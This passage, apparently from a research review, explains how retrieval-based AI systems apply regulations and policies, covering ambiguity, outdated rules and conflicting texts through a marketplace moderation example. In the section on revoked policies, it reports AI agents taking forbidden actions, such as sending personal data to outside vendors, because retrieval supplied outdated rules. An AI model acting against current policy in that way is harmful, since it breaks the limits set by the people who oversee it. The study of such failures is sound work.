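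It is less clear that other answers marked wrong were errors. The two questions that systems most often got wrong asked whether an AI system that does a narrow supporting task, such as removing duplicate records, counts as high-risk when it serves a use on the Act's high-risk list. The expert required a clear "no", and nearly every system answered "not necessarily". That answer has some basis in the law, because the exemption for narrow tasks does not apply to a system that profiles people, as a sample conversation in the challenge explains. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these two failures may partly reflect the expert's preference.

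### Judging compliance with the article supplied

Applying a regulation to a particular product is harder than explaining it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply regulations, using 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems. Each model received the relevant article of the AI Act and an extract, and rated the probability of compliance from 1 to 5. The models did not have to search for the article, so this is in effect a gold condition.

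Three people with legal training rated each extract, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the median of the three. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weakest model, o3-mini, scored 0.624 on the same texts. It rated 54% of the extracts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower, so a company relying on it would too often conclude that its product complied.

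The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a similar scale, which limits what a score on this test can show. On one extract about credit scoring, they gave ratings of 1, 5 and 5. A model that disagrees with the middle rating of 5 has not necessarily made a mistake that more text could correct. The experts' figure also doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than they were, because the two statistics differ and the middle of three ratings is steadier than any one of them. The models date from 2025, and a language model wrote the extracts, although the experts found them plausible.

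### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval systems. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* quotes companies selling them that described retrieval as "eliminating" or avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as true. The peer-reviewed version, by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), was the first study to test such products.

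The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false information more than 17% of the time, according to *AI on Trial*, a summary from Stanford HAI, the university institute behind the study. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers, gives the published rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4.

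Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool both had access to large professional collections of law. Compared with GPT-4, used here as a stand-in for a system without retrieval, Lexis+ AI gave about 60% fewer false answers and Westlaw's tool gave about 23% fewer. The comparison is rough because the companies kept the workings of their products private, and each product may have differed from GPT-4 in ways other than retrieval.

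The figures are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products. The study's rates are still good evidence against the promise that retrieval eliminates false answers, but they don't reliably show how often the current tools make mistakes.

### When looking up guidance is enough

For the insulin-pump tubing, retrieval is enough if someone has written an entry on parts, the search finds it, no later version has replaced it, its wording clearly covers this tubing, and the model applies it correctly. The system also needs information about whether the tubing fits other equipment, which the entry cannot provide.

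These conditions can fail separately. A law can be written down, easy to find and clear, but out of date. An amendment to the AI Act with new deadlines and prohibitions took effect on 27 July 2026, while Virgolin and colleagues were running their challenge on the earlier text. A system that retrieves the original Act without error will now give some wrong answers.

A marketplace can find out which condition failed by rerunning its wrong decisions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to do this for questions answered by web search. The tester first gives the model only the correct sources. If the answer is now right, the tester adds back everything the original search returned. If the model then goes wrong, the other results distracted it, and the marketplace should make its search more selective. If the model stays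 right, the original search probably missed the entry. If the model gets the tubing wrong with only the correct entry in its prompt, better search will not help, and the marketplace has to examine the model, the facts it had about the listing and the wording of the entry.

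## When the retrieved text is ambiguous

Even when a search returns the right passage, the passage can support two different decisions. Once the marketplace's AI moderator has the FAQ entry banning parts that work only with a banned device, it can remove the insulin-pump tubing. Then a seller lists a padded carrying case moulded to fit the same pump. One moderator might remove the case because it is useless without the pump, while another might allow it because the pump works without a case, so the case isn't a "part".

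### Four ways for a text to be unclear

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have a single meaning with a fuzzy boundary. "Prescription medical device" is ambiguous. It could mean a device that people can lawfully buy only with a prescription, or any device that doctors prescribe, including compression stockings that anyone can buy in a pharmacy. A definition that picks one of these meanings removes the ambiguity.

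A rule against selling medical supplies "close to" their expiry date is vague. It clearly covers supplies with two days left and not those with two years left, but no particular day marks the boundary. The marketplace could replace the phrase with a number, such as 60 days, but numbers don't suit every rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* contrasts speed limits with laws against careless driving, which have to cover behaviour too varied for any single measurement.

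Vague information about a case can make a precise rule look vague. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer that his two children were over 21. The officer replied that this was too vague, because the insurance could cover some children up to their 26th birthday. The age limit was clear, but the officer didn't know whether the children had reached it.

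It can also be unclear whether a general term covers a case that its author did not foresee. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), an English case discussed in the encyclopedia, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind a tractor. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that the law was meant to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels could damage them. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" means in English, but they disagreed about what the word covered in this law. The answer might have been different under a law that taxed vehicles.

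Rules have clear central cases but leave doubt about unexpected ones. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature *open texture*, a term he borrowed from Friedrich Waismann, who had in mind the possibility that a word could become vague in extreme, imaginary circumstances. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, Hart was mainly making a policy argument that officials should leave room for discretion when they apply rules. For example, a marketplace that tried to decide the status of every future product in advance would sometimes commit itself to a bad decision about a product nobody had imagined.

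Finally, the texts may not mention the item at all. Suppose the FAQ had instead listed tubing, cartridges and sensors as banned parts and had not mentioned cases. Lawyers have rules of thumb, known as canons, for interpreting such texts. One canon treats a list as complete, so the marketplace would allow the case. But if the list only gives examples, the omission doesn't show whether cases are allowed.

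### Whether more guidance can settle the matter

The marketplace could deal with the carrying case by adding a second FAQ entry: "A part is anything the device needs in order to work." The pump works without the case, so the listing stays up. Then someone lists a case with a built-in cooling pack. Insulin spoils in the heat, so it is unclear whether the pump "needs" the cooling pack. A third entry could define "need", but it would raise further questions. Somebody has to decide how to apply every text, including one that explains another text, so it can seem that no amount of guidance would be enough.

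Ludwig Wittgenstein examined this regress in *Philosophical Investigations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Saul Kripke's well-known arithmetic version. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person had always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations. Citing a general instruction for adding doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret its words too.

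Kripke called the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but it is hard to name a fact that refutes it. The argument suggests that no text can exclude every misreading by itself, but it doesn't follow that people never know what a rule requires. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on the central passage, Wittgenstein opposed the idea that understanding always depends on an interpretation. People also show that they understand a rule by how they follow it. For example, a moderator doesn't need a definition of "pump" before removing a listing for an insulin pump.

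In practice, an authoritative answer only has to settle the case at hand. In a hypothetical from *Law and Language*, the magistrate writes "fine: five shillings" in the court record after Burr's conviction. The bailiff then collects five shillings rather than weighing the fine against other considerations, because the court had the authority to end the dispute. Similarly, if a policy manager with authority rules that the carrying case may stay up, it stays up, even if doubts remain about the word "part".

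That ruling doesn't settle how to handle the cooling pack. But the marketplace only has to resolve doubts about listings it receives, and one answer can cover many of them. An FAQ entry is still very useful if it settles a thousand listings for tubing, even if moderators still disagree about two unusual products.

### Measuring disagreement with entropy

An organisation can find out which rules cause disagreement by giving the same cases to several interpreters and comparing their decisions. In one study, He and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, did this with language models and then tested two remedies: prescribing a method of interpretation and rewriting the rule.

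They measured disagreement by *entropy*. If a share *p* of the panel answers yes and the rest answer no, the entropy in bits is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

For a panel of ten, a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, a 9–1 split has 0.47 bits, and a 5–5 split has 1 bit, the maximum. A single dissenter therefore raises entropy to almost half its maximum. Entropy does not depend on which side is in the majority, so a 9–1 vote to remove a listing has the same entropy as a 9–1 vote to allow it.

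He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. They applied the rules to conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five open models (two from Google's Gemma family, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and Meta's Llama 3.3) judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. In a first round with 1,000 conversations, the models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules.

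The most disputed rule required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The models agreed about it in only 6% of conversations, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If someone asks for a soup recipe, one model may mark the reply as breaking the rule because it recognises no rights, while another rates it as compliant because it denies none. The wording leaves open whether the rule applies to such a reply at all.

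### Prescribing a method of interpretation

He et al.'s first remedy was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, without changing the rules. They drew on two approaches among American judges: purposivists favour the interpretation that advances a law's purpose, while textualists concentrate on the text (Congressional Research Service, 2018). He et al. turned these approaches into "broad" and "narrow" instructions. They added ten more specific methods based on legal canons, such as giving a specific provision priority over a general one.

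They tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations, once with no method and once with each of the twelve. The table gives the average entropy across the five models.

| What the response must do | No method | Most effective method | Least effective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
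| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The most effective method reduced entropy by between a quarter and a third. An organisation could expect a smaller reduction, because it would have to choose a method before seeing the results. Much disagreement also remained. A 4–1 split in a panel of five has an entropy of 0.72, so the average of 0.55 is equivalent to one dissenter in about three-quarters of the conversations.

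No method was best for every rule. Telling the models to treat any list as complete worked best for the rules on equality and human control but worst for the rule on assumptions. Some instructions also caused new disagreements. For the rule on humanity's benefit, eleven of the twelve methods added more entropy to the average conversation where the models had agreed than they removed from the average conversation where the models had disagreed. Total disagreement still fell because the models had rarely agreed before.

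### Rewriting the rule

For the second remedy, He and colleagues used one model, Qwen2.5-32B, as the whole panel. It judged each conversation twelve times, once with each method of interpretation. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules on which the twelve verdicts differed most.

The researchers tried two ways to produce the new wording. In the first, they showed the smaller model three difficult conversations, had it propose ten versions at a time, and kept the version that caused the least disagreement. In the second, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. The next table shows the rewrites they selected, with some wording shortened.

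| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and other rights | Do not infringe those rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |
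| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates those freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

Entropy fell by 72% to 95%. With twelve verdicts, an 11–1 split has an entropy of 0.41, so the first rule's drop is equivalent to going from one dissenting verdict in every conversation to one in about 8% of conversations.

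### What agreement proves

Some of this agreement probably comes from changes in what the rules require. Three of the five rewrites replace a requirement to do something with a prohibition. For example, a rule to oppose torture becomes a rule not to promote it, so almost any ordinary reply, such as a soup recipe, complies. The new rule is also weaker, since a chatbot could describe a government's use of torture neutrally without breaking it.

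He et al. asked seven people whether the rewrites had substantially changed the meaning, and most accepted the selected versions. Support was weaker for the rule on torture, which averaged 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved). The annotators accepted only one of the five rewrites produced by the simpler method. That method turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement that every response include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but that has little to do with the original rule.

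The same model also judged the rewrites during development and in the final test. Although the final test used new conversations, the rewriting may have found wording that this particular model applies consistently but that other models or people might still disagree about.

The choice of panel affects which rules look ambiguous. The five models disagreed more about the rule on equality than about any other. But when a single model applied the twelve methods to that rule, the verdicts were among the most consistent for any of the 56 rules. The five models agreed on the rule on torture in 76% of conversations, but that rule ranked third for disagreement among the twelve methods. Changing the method within one model therefore doesn't reproduce the differences between models.

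Models can also agree because they share a tendency. Without a prescribed method, all five models leaned towards broad interpretations on average, though this varied by rule. If ten models all allow the carrying case, they may all be using the ordinary meaning of "part", which the marketplace has rejected in a text they don't have. Repeating the question would not reveal the error, just as it didn't when Wu and Xiao's model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

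Even a good rewrite is only a proposal until somebody with authority over the marketplace's policy adopts it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that institutions usually settle a disputed term through a known procedure with identifiable authors, and others can appeal. A model that settles the term silently bypasses this procedure. The researchers accept that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the rule-maker's intent, and they recommend human review at the end.

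### Whether models can predict human disagreement

Human review takes time, so an organisation might want to use models to find the rules that people would disagree about. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 university speech policies and 20 cases based on real campus controversies. Thirty American adults judged each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, independents and Democrats. For every case, they answered whether the policy permitted it and whether the policy prohibited it.

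The researchers then had a language model play people with various identities and answer the same questions. The two sets of answers ranked the policies by ambiguity in a moderately similar order, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. Asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well. For policies the researchers had designed to sound clearer or less clear than they were, the direct ratings gave nearly the reverse of the intended order.

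A system therefore shouldn't judge whether a rule is contested by how clear its wording seems. A checklist made for one kind of document may work better. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Hall and Paschal in which a model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

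### A test for contested meaning

When readers disagree about a listing, they may lack a text or a fact, or some of them may have made a mistake. The marketplace can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

1. Give the listing and the current guidance to several models and several experienced moderators. Each decides independently whether to remove it, allow it or answer "can't tell", and names the passage and the facts behind the decision.
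2. Add every other governing passage, including definitions, exceptions and relevant past rulings, and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, text was missing.
3. If it remains, fix the facts that readers had assumed differently. For the carrying case, the marketplace might specify that it fits only this pump and contains no electronics. Then ask once more. If the disagreement disappears now, a fact was missing.
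4. If only the models still disagree, suspect model error. If competent people still disagree, the meaning is contested, and somebody with authority has to settle it.

For the carrying case, the second step might find an entry that excludes "items for storage or transport" from the ban on parts. If everyone then allows the listing, the marketplace had a rule-knowledge gap. If no such entry exists and the moderators still disagree about whether a "part" must help the pump to run, the meaning is contested. If all the moderators allow the listing and two of the models still remove it, the models are probably wrong. Models make mistakes even with the right documents. On ModerationBench, models that disagreed often cited different rules from the same policy.

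The "can't tell" option is useful because doubt and disagreement can have different causes. In Dong and colleagues' measure, each answer counts as 1 if the rule permits the case, 0 if it prohibits it and 0.5 if the reader is undecided. If the average is *x*, the score for the case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which runs from 0 to 1. The score is 1 if ten moderators all answer "can't tell", and also if five firmly allow the listing and five firmly remove it. Splitting the score into the part due to each reader's own doubt and the part due to differences between readers can distinguish the two situations.

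If all the moderators are undecided, the guidance may not cover the case or a fact may be missing. If they give firm but opposite answers, they probably interpret the rule differently. Dong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Judgment Sieve*, which found that extra context helped when individuals were unsure and discussion helped when they disagreed. Using the same remedy for both problems tended to reduce one and worsen the other.

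The test can go wrong if a governing passage exists but nobody finds it. The moderators will then disagree about the carrying case even though an overlooked training manual decides it, and the marketplace will mistake missing guidance for a contested meaning. The marketplace can reduce this risk by recording which collections it searched and asking the people responsible for the policy whether other guidance exists. It should also run the test on some cases where everyone agrees. In the Öcalan case, both human reviewers reached the same wrong result because neither had the 2017 guidance, so a test run only when reviewers disagreed would have missed the error.

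The models may also come to agree for the wrong reason. They may follow the outcome of an added past ruling even if it differs from the current case in an important fact, or they may rely on an added entry that is no longer in force. The marketplace should therefore check which passage changed each model's answer and whether that passage governs the listing.

People may keep disagreeing because some of them dislike the rule. A moderator who thinks patients should be able to buy spare equipment cheaply may interpret "part" as narrowly as possible. Asking people for the passage behind each decision helps to expose this, but it won't always separate what they think the rule means from what they think it should be. The two can be closely connected, as in *Garner v Burr*, where the courts had to weigh the purpose of protecting roads against the principle that criminal laws should be clear.

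When competent people disagree, one side may still have the better argument. The encyclopedia's discussion of the case points out that the disagreement between the magistrates and the appeal judges does not by itself show whether the law already had an answer. The marketplace still needs a ruling on the carrying case, and whoever makes it should see the reasons on both sides as well as the number of votes.

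## When the retrieved text is out of date or contradicted

A clearly worded passage can lead to the wrong decision if it is no longer in force or if another current text contradicts it. Suppose the marketplace replaced its vague rule about medical supplies "close to" their expiry date with a ban on supplies within 30 days of expiry, and later extended the limit to 60 days. A seller then lists sterile pump tubing that expires in 45 days. The new limit bans this listing, which the old one would have allowed. The old limit is *superseded text*, meaning guidance that a later version has replaced or withdrawn. If the search returns only the old limit, the AI moderator has a rule-knowledge gap, but nothing in its prompt suggests that a text is missing.

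### Why similarity search cannot see age

The two versions of the rule differ by one number, so they match a question about expiry dates almost equally well. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the same example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. Embeddings capture numbers especially poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could tell texts apart by their numerical details. The models were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, similarity depended more on how numbers look than on how large they are. The embedding for a limit of 60 days may therefore be closer to the one for 600 days than to the one for 59.

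When new text arrives, a system could instead try to identify the passage it replaces by looking for stored passages that closely resemble it. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this on 98 pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted an original had an average similarity to it of 0.81, while paraphrases averaged 0.80. Changing one value alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. The sample was small and Yadav works for a company with a competing product, but the two groups overlapped so much that no similarity threshold could have separated them reliably.

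### What an outdated passage does to the answer

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage outdated text does to a model's answers, using facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Three language models answered 10,000 questions about these facts. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

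The table compares two conditions. In the first, the model received the current passage and two irrelevant ones. In the second, an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, none outdated | Wrong, none outdated | Correct, one outdated | Wrong, one outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
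| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

One outdated passage more than tripled the rate of wrong answers for every model tested. Irrelevant passages did much less harm. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 92.6% of questions correctly when given six of them.

The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only the outdated passage than when it found neither version, in which case they usually answered that they didn't know. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of the passages' dates.

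Ouyang and colleagues also tried a search engine that gave older documents lower scores. The share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with the current document also fell, from 87% to 70%. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, though no order was best for every model. When the prompt contained only the current and outdated passages, Llama 3.1 70B did best with the newest first (90% correct). Qwen 2.5 7B got 42% correct with that order and 70% with the newest last.

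### When a rule applies

A system that prefers newer text can choose the wrong rule when an older one governs the case. A rule is in force from its start date until its end date, if it has one, and only for the people, places and things within its scope. It may also enter into force before it starts to apply. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January.

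Some databases therefore store both when a fact holds (*valid time*) and when somebody recorded it (*transaction time*). If the marketplace posts the 60-day limit on 10 March and it takes effect on 1 April, a listing from 20 March falls under the 30-day limit, even though the newer text is already in the collection.

A later text can also change an earlier one without replacing all of it. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests language models on several such changes to laws. A new law may repeal only part of an old one, correct an error in a threshold, or extend a temporary rule. It may also replace an old rule without mentioning it, for example by setting new tax brackets, and a program that looks for the word "repealed" would miss that change.

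The law in force when an event happened may differ from the law in force when a court decides the case. Courts usually apply the earlier version, with exceptions such as milder criminal laws that also cover earlier acts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested LLMs on this problem using Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code had replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the older law still governed many disputes. For example, it could govern a guarantee given in 2016 even if the court decided the case in 2023.

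Nine models read the facts and claims of each case and named the governing provisions and their versions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the court's citations, every model scored above 0.70 when the Code applied and below 0.25 when older law did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Code to cases governed by older law.

The models knew most of the relevant law. In a separate quiz, they recognised whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time. When a short reminder told them to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied retroactively, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases rose from below 0.15 to 0.47, but Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. Limiting the search to texts valid on a certain date would not fix this error by itself, because the system could still choose the wrong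 date.

### TimelyRAG: a probation rule with an exception

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, developed a way to include dates in the ranking of search results. In one of their examples, a university raises the grade average that students need to avoid academic probation from 2.0 to 2.5 after 2022. In another, students who enrolled before 2021 keep the old graduation rules. Suppose a university made the same exception for probation, and take students with an average of 2.3:

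| Enrolled | Term in question | Threshold | On probation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Autumn 2022 | 2.0 | No |
| 2021 | Autumn 2023 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 2020 | Autumn 2023 | 2.0 | No |

The newest threshold gives the wrong answer for two of the three students. To answer correctly for all three, the system needs both versions of the rule, the exception, and each student's enrolment year, which has to come from the student's record.

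TimelyRAG starts with an ordinary search and then reorders the results:

1. It identifies the date that the question concerns and the period in which each candidate's relevant clause is valid. If either is missing, it uses the date of the question or the date on which the document entered the collection.
2. It calculates a distance in time. The main part is zero if the date falls within the valid period, and otherwise grows with the gap to the nearest end of the period. Smaller terms compare the other available dates.
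3. It converts the distance into a time match, which is highest for the smallest distance.
4. It ranks the candidates by (1 − *α*) × text match + *α* × time match. The weight *α* is larger when the question refers to a specific time.

Suppose someone asks in 2024 about probation in autumn 2021. In a simplified calculation with invented numbers, the old rule has a text match of 0.80 and a time match of 1, and the new rule has 0.84 and 0.37. If *α* is 0.7, the old rule scores 0.24 + 0.70 = 0.94 and the new one scores 0.25 + 0.26 = 0.51, so the old rule ranks first despite its slightly lower text match. But the formula has no term for who the student is, so it would not by itself find the exception for someone who enrolled in 2020.

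Nam and colleagues tested TimelyRAG on 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. A language model wrote the questions and documents, so results may differ on real regulations. The researchers scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents were nearer the top. Keyword search scored 0.209, and TimelyRAG raised this to 0.282.

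Removing every candidate whose dates didn't fit lowered the score to 0.168. Filtering with the correct dates from the answer key raised it to 0.332. The automatic filter therefore probably discarded some of the right documents because it misread or lacked their dates. When a document's dates seem wrong, TimelyRAG ranks it lower instead of removing it, so an error does less damage.

However, TimelyRAG can't recover a document that the initial search missed. On the university questions, a correct document appeared in the top ten for only 34% of questions, up from 31.6% with keyword search alone. Better ranking still improved the final answers. GPT-5, acting as judge, chose the answers based on TimelyRAG's results in 56% to 66% of comparisons and those based on ordinary search in 13% to 15%.

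### VersionRAG: storing each version separately

A system can also label every passage with its version before anyone searches. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) organises a collection as a graph with five levels: categories, documents, versions of each document, passages within each version, and changes between versions. Some changes come from published change logs. For the rest, a program compares consecutive versions and a language model describes the differences.

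A language model classifies each question as being about a document's content, the versions that exist, or a change between versions. If the question names a version, the system searches only passages from that version. If the question is about a change, the system looks up the stored description of that change instead of working it out from two similar passages.

Huwiler and colleagues tested VersionRAG on 100 questions about 34 software documentation files. It answered 90% correctly with the best of three language models, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. It got all 20 content questions that named a version right, while ordinary retrieval got 55%. It answered six of the ten questions about changes that no change log mentioned. With a small model, Llama 3 8B, its overall score was only 55%, against 47% for ordinary retrieval, partly because the small model misclassified questions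 more often.

VersionRAG suits software documentation because people often ask about a numbered version. A marketplace moderator usually knows when a seller posted a listing but not which version of the policy was in force. VersionRAG can't convert a calendar date into a version, so the marketplace would have to store start and end dates for every version. It would also have to relabel past rulings made under the 30-day limit.

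### Revoked policies that agents still follow

Storing the right dates has no effect if the software ignores them when it searches. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found this problem in agent-memory systems, which store what an AI agent learns for use in later sessions. When a newer fact contradicts an old one, many of these systems keep the old fact but mark it as invalid, which preserves a history that people can audit.

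The researchers tested five systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) in nine scenarios. In each scenario they stored a revoked policy and its replacement, asked an ordinary question, and gave the retrieved text to a language model, which had to choose an action. In one scenario, the revoked policy let employees send personal data to outside vendors, and the current policy prohibited it. Nine models attempted each scenario ten times.

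Two systems returned both the revoked policy and its replacement. Graphiti did so by default, while mem0 did so only after the researchers turned off a setting that hides expired records. Both ranked the revoked policy higher in every scenario. Shen and colleagues suggest that the search favoured the revoked policies because their wording was more absolute. The models then took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1%. The rate for individual models ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33%.

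The models took the forbidden action in 81% of trials when the prompt contained no separate rule against it, and in 12.9% when it contained one. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the separate rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Checking validity at the moment of reading

Marking the old policy as invalid made no difference because the mark was in a separate database field, and the application copied only the policy text into the prompt. The model received two contradictory policies with nothing to show which one was current. Telling the model to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate of forbidden actions only from 43.1% to 37.2%, since it still had to guess which facts were superseded. When the researchers excluded marked records from the search, the rate fell to zero.

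This filter works only if a person or program has marked the old record. Shen and colleagues also gave the systems contradictory policies as ordinary prose and let the software detect the replacement. Three of the five systems recorded none of the nine revocations, Graphiti recorded four, and Zep recorded six. Zep did not show the marks to the application, so it couldn't filter by them.

The researchers then built a guard that checks retrieved records before the model receives them. It removes any record marked as revoked. If two records give incompatible values for the same subject, it removes the older one. With the guard, forbidden actions on Zep fell only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and on Graphiti and cognee they increased slightly. Across the tests with ordinary prose, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records, because two valid texts can appear to conflict. The two probation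 thresholds, for example, look incompatible but apply to different students.

When records had no dates, an early version of the guard kept whichever one the search had ranked higher. This was the revoked record, and the rate of forbidden actions on one system rose from 0% to 100%. If the final version can't tell which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

Yadav's system, MemStrata, avoids the comparison by storing each fact under its subject and the property it describes, such as "pump tubing, minimum shelf life". A new value automatically retires the old one. In tests on simple statements, the share of questions answered with an old value fell from 15–40% to 3% or less. But this method would also retire the 2.0 threshold that still applies to students who enrolled earlier, unless the description included the enrolment year.

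### A record of replacements with gaps

Someone can also check a finished answer by looking up whether the documents it cites are still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four language models as checkers, using internet technical standards. Each checker received an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. When the checkers had a correct record of which standards had been replaced, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors.

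The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. The table shows how many of those errors each model caught.

| Model | No record | Record with gaps | Same record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models had enough information to catch many of these errors but usually relied on the record instead. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. A warning that the record might omit replacements helped three of the models much more, but it brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had updated without replacing, compared with none when it relied on the record.

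A marketplace can reduce this risk by recording when someone last confirmed that each rule was current. An entry such as "policy team confirmed, 1 December" is much better evidence that a rule is current than an empty "replaced by" field.

### When two current texts conflict

Two texts can also contradict each other while both are in force. *Policy Central* (2026) identified 26 conflicts among 302 pairs of provisions from one police department's policy library. The researchers had selected the pairs to include more conflicts than usual, and experts had not yet labelled them, so the result doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

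*ContextLens* (2026) sets out three traditional legal rules for resolving conflicts between laws: a higher law prevails over a lower one, a specific law over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. He and colleagues explain that in the United States, for example, federal law takes precedence over conflicting state regulations. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) notes that an AI system may have to check a law's rank, date and specificity together to find the provision that applies.

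Ranking sources by authority, recency and specificity can give conflicting results. For example, the marketplace's public policy might ban all parts for prescription medical devices, while a newer FAQ entry allows tubing in sealed sterile packaging. The policy has more authority, but the FAQ entry is newer and more specific, so a simple vote across the three criteria would favour it two to one. Xu's system settles contradictions by a similar vote on recency, authority and user feedback, so a recent, popular chat message could override an official policy.

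It is better to find out whether the policy team had authorised the FAQ's writers to create exceptions. If it had, the FAQ entry is a valid exception and the marketplace can allow the tubing. If the writers could only explain the policy, the ban stands until the policy team changes it. If nobody knows, the system should present both passages and say that they conflict. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) similarly argues that a legal search system should show users unresolved conflicts and let people with legal authority resolve them.

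To apply such an order, a system must track where each rule came from. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for Italian criminal law that labels the rules it learned from past judgments. Italian judges may take guidance from earlier judgments, but these do not become part of the criminal code. The label lets a judge see whether a suggested outcome relies on the code alone.

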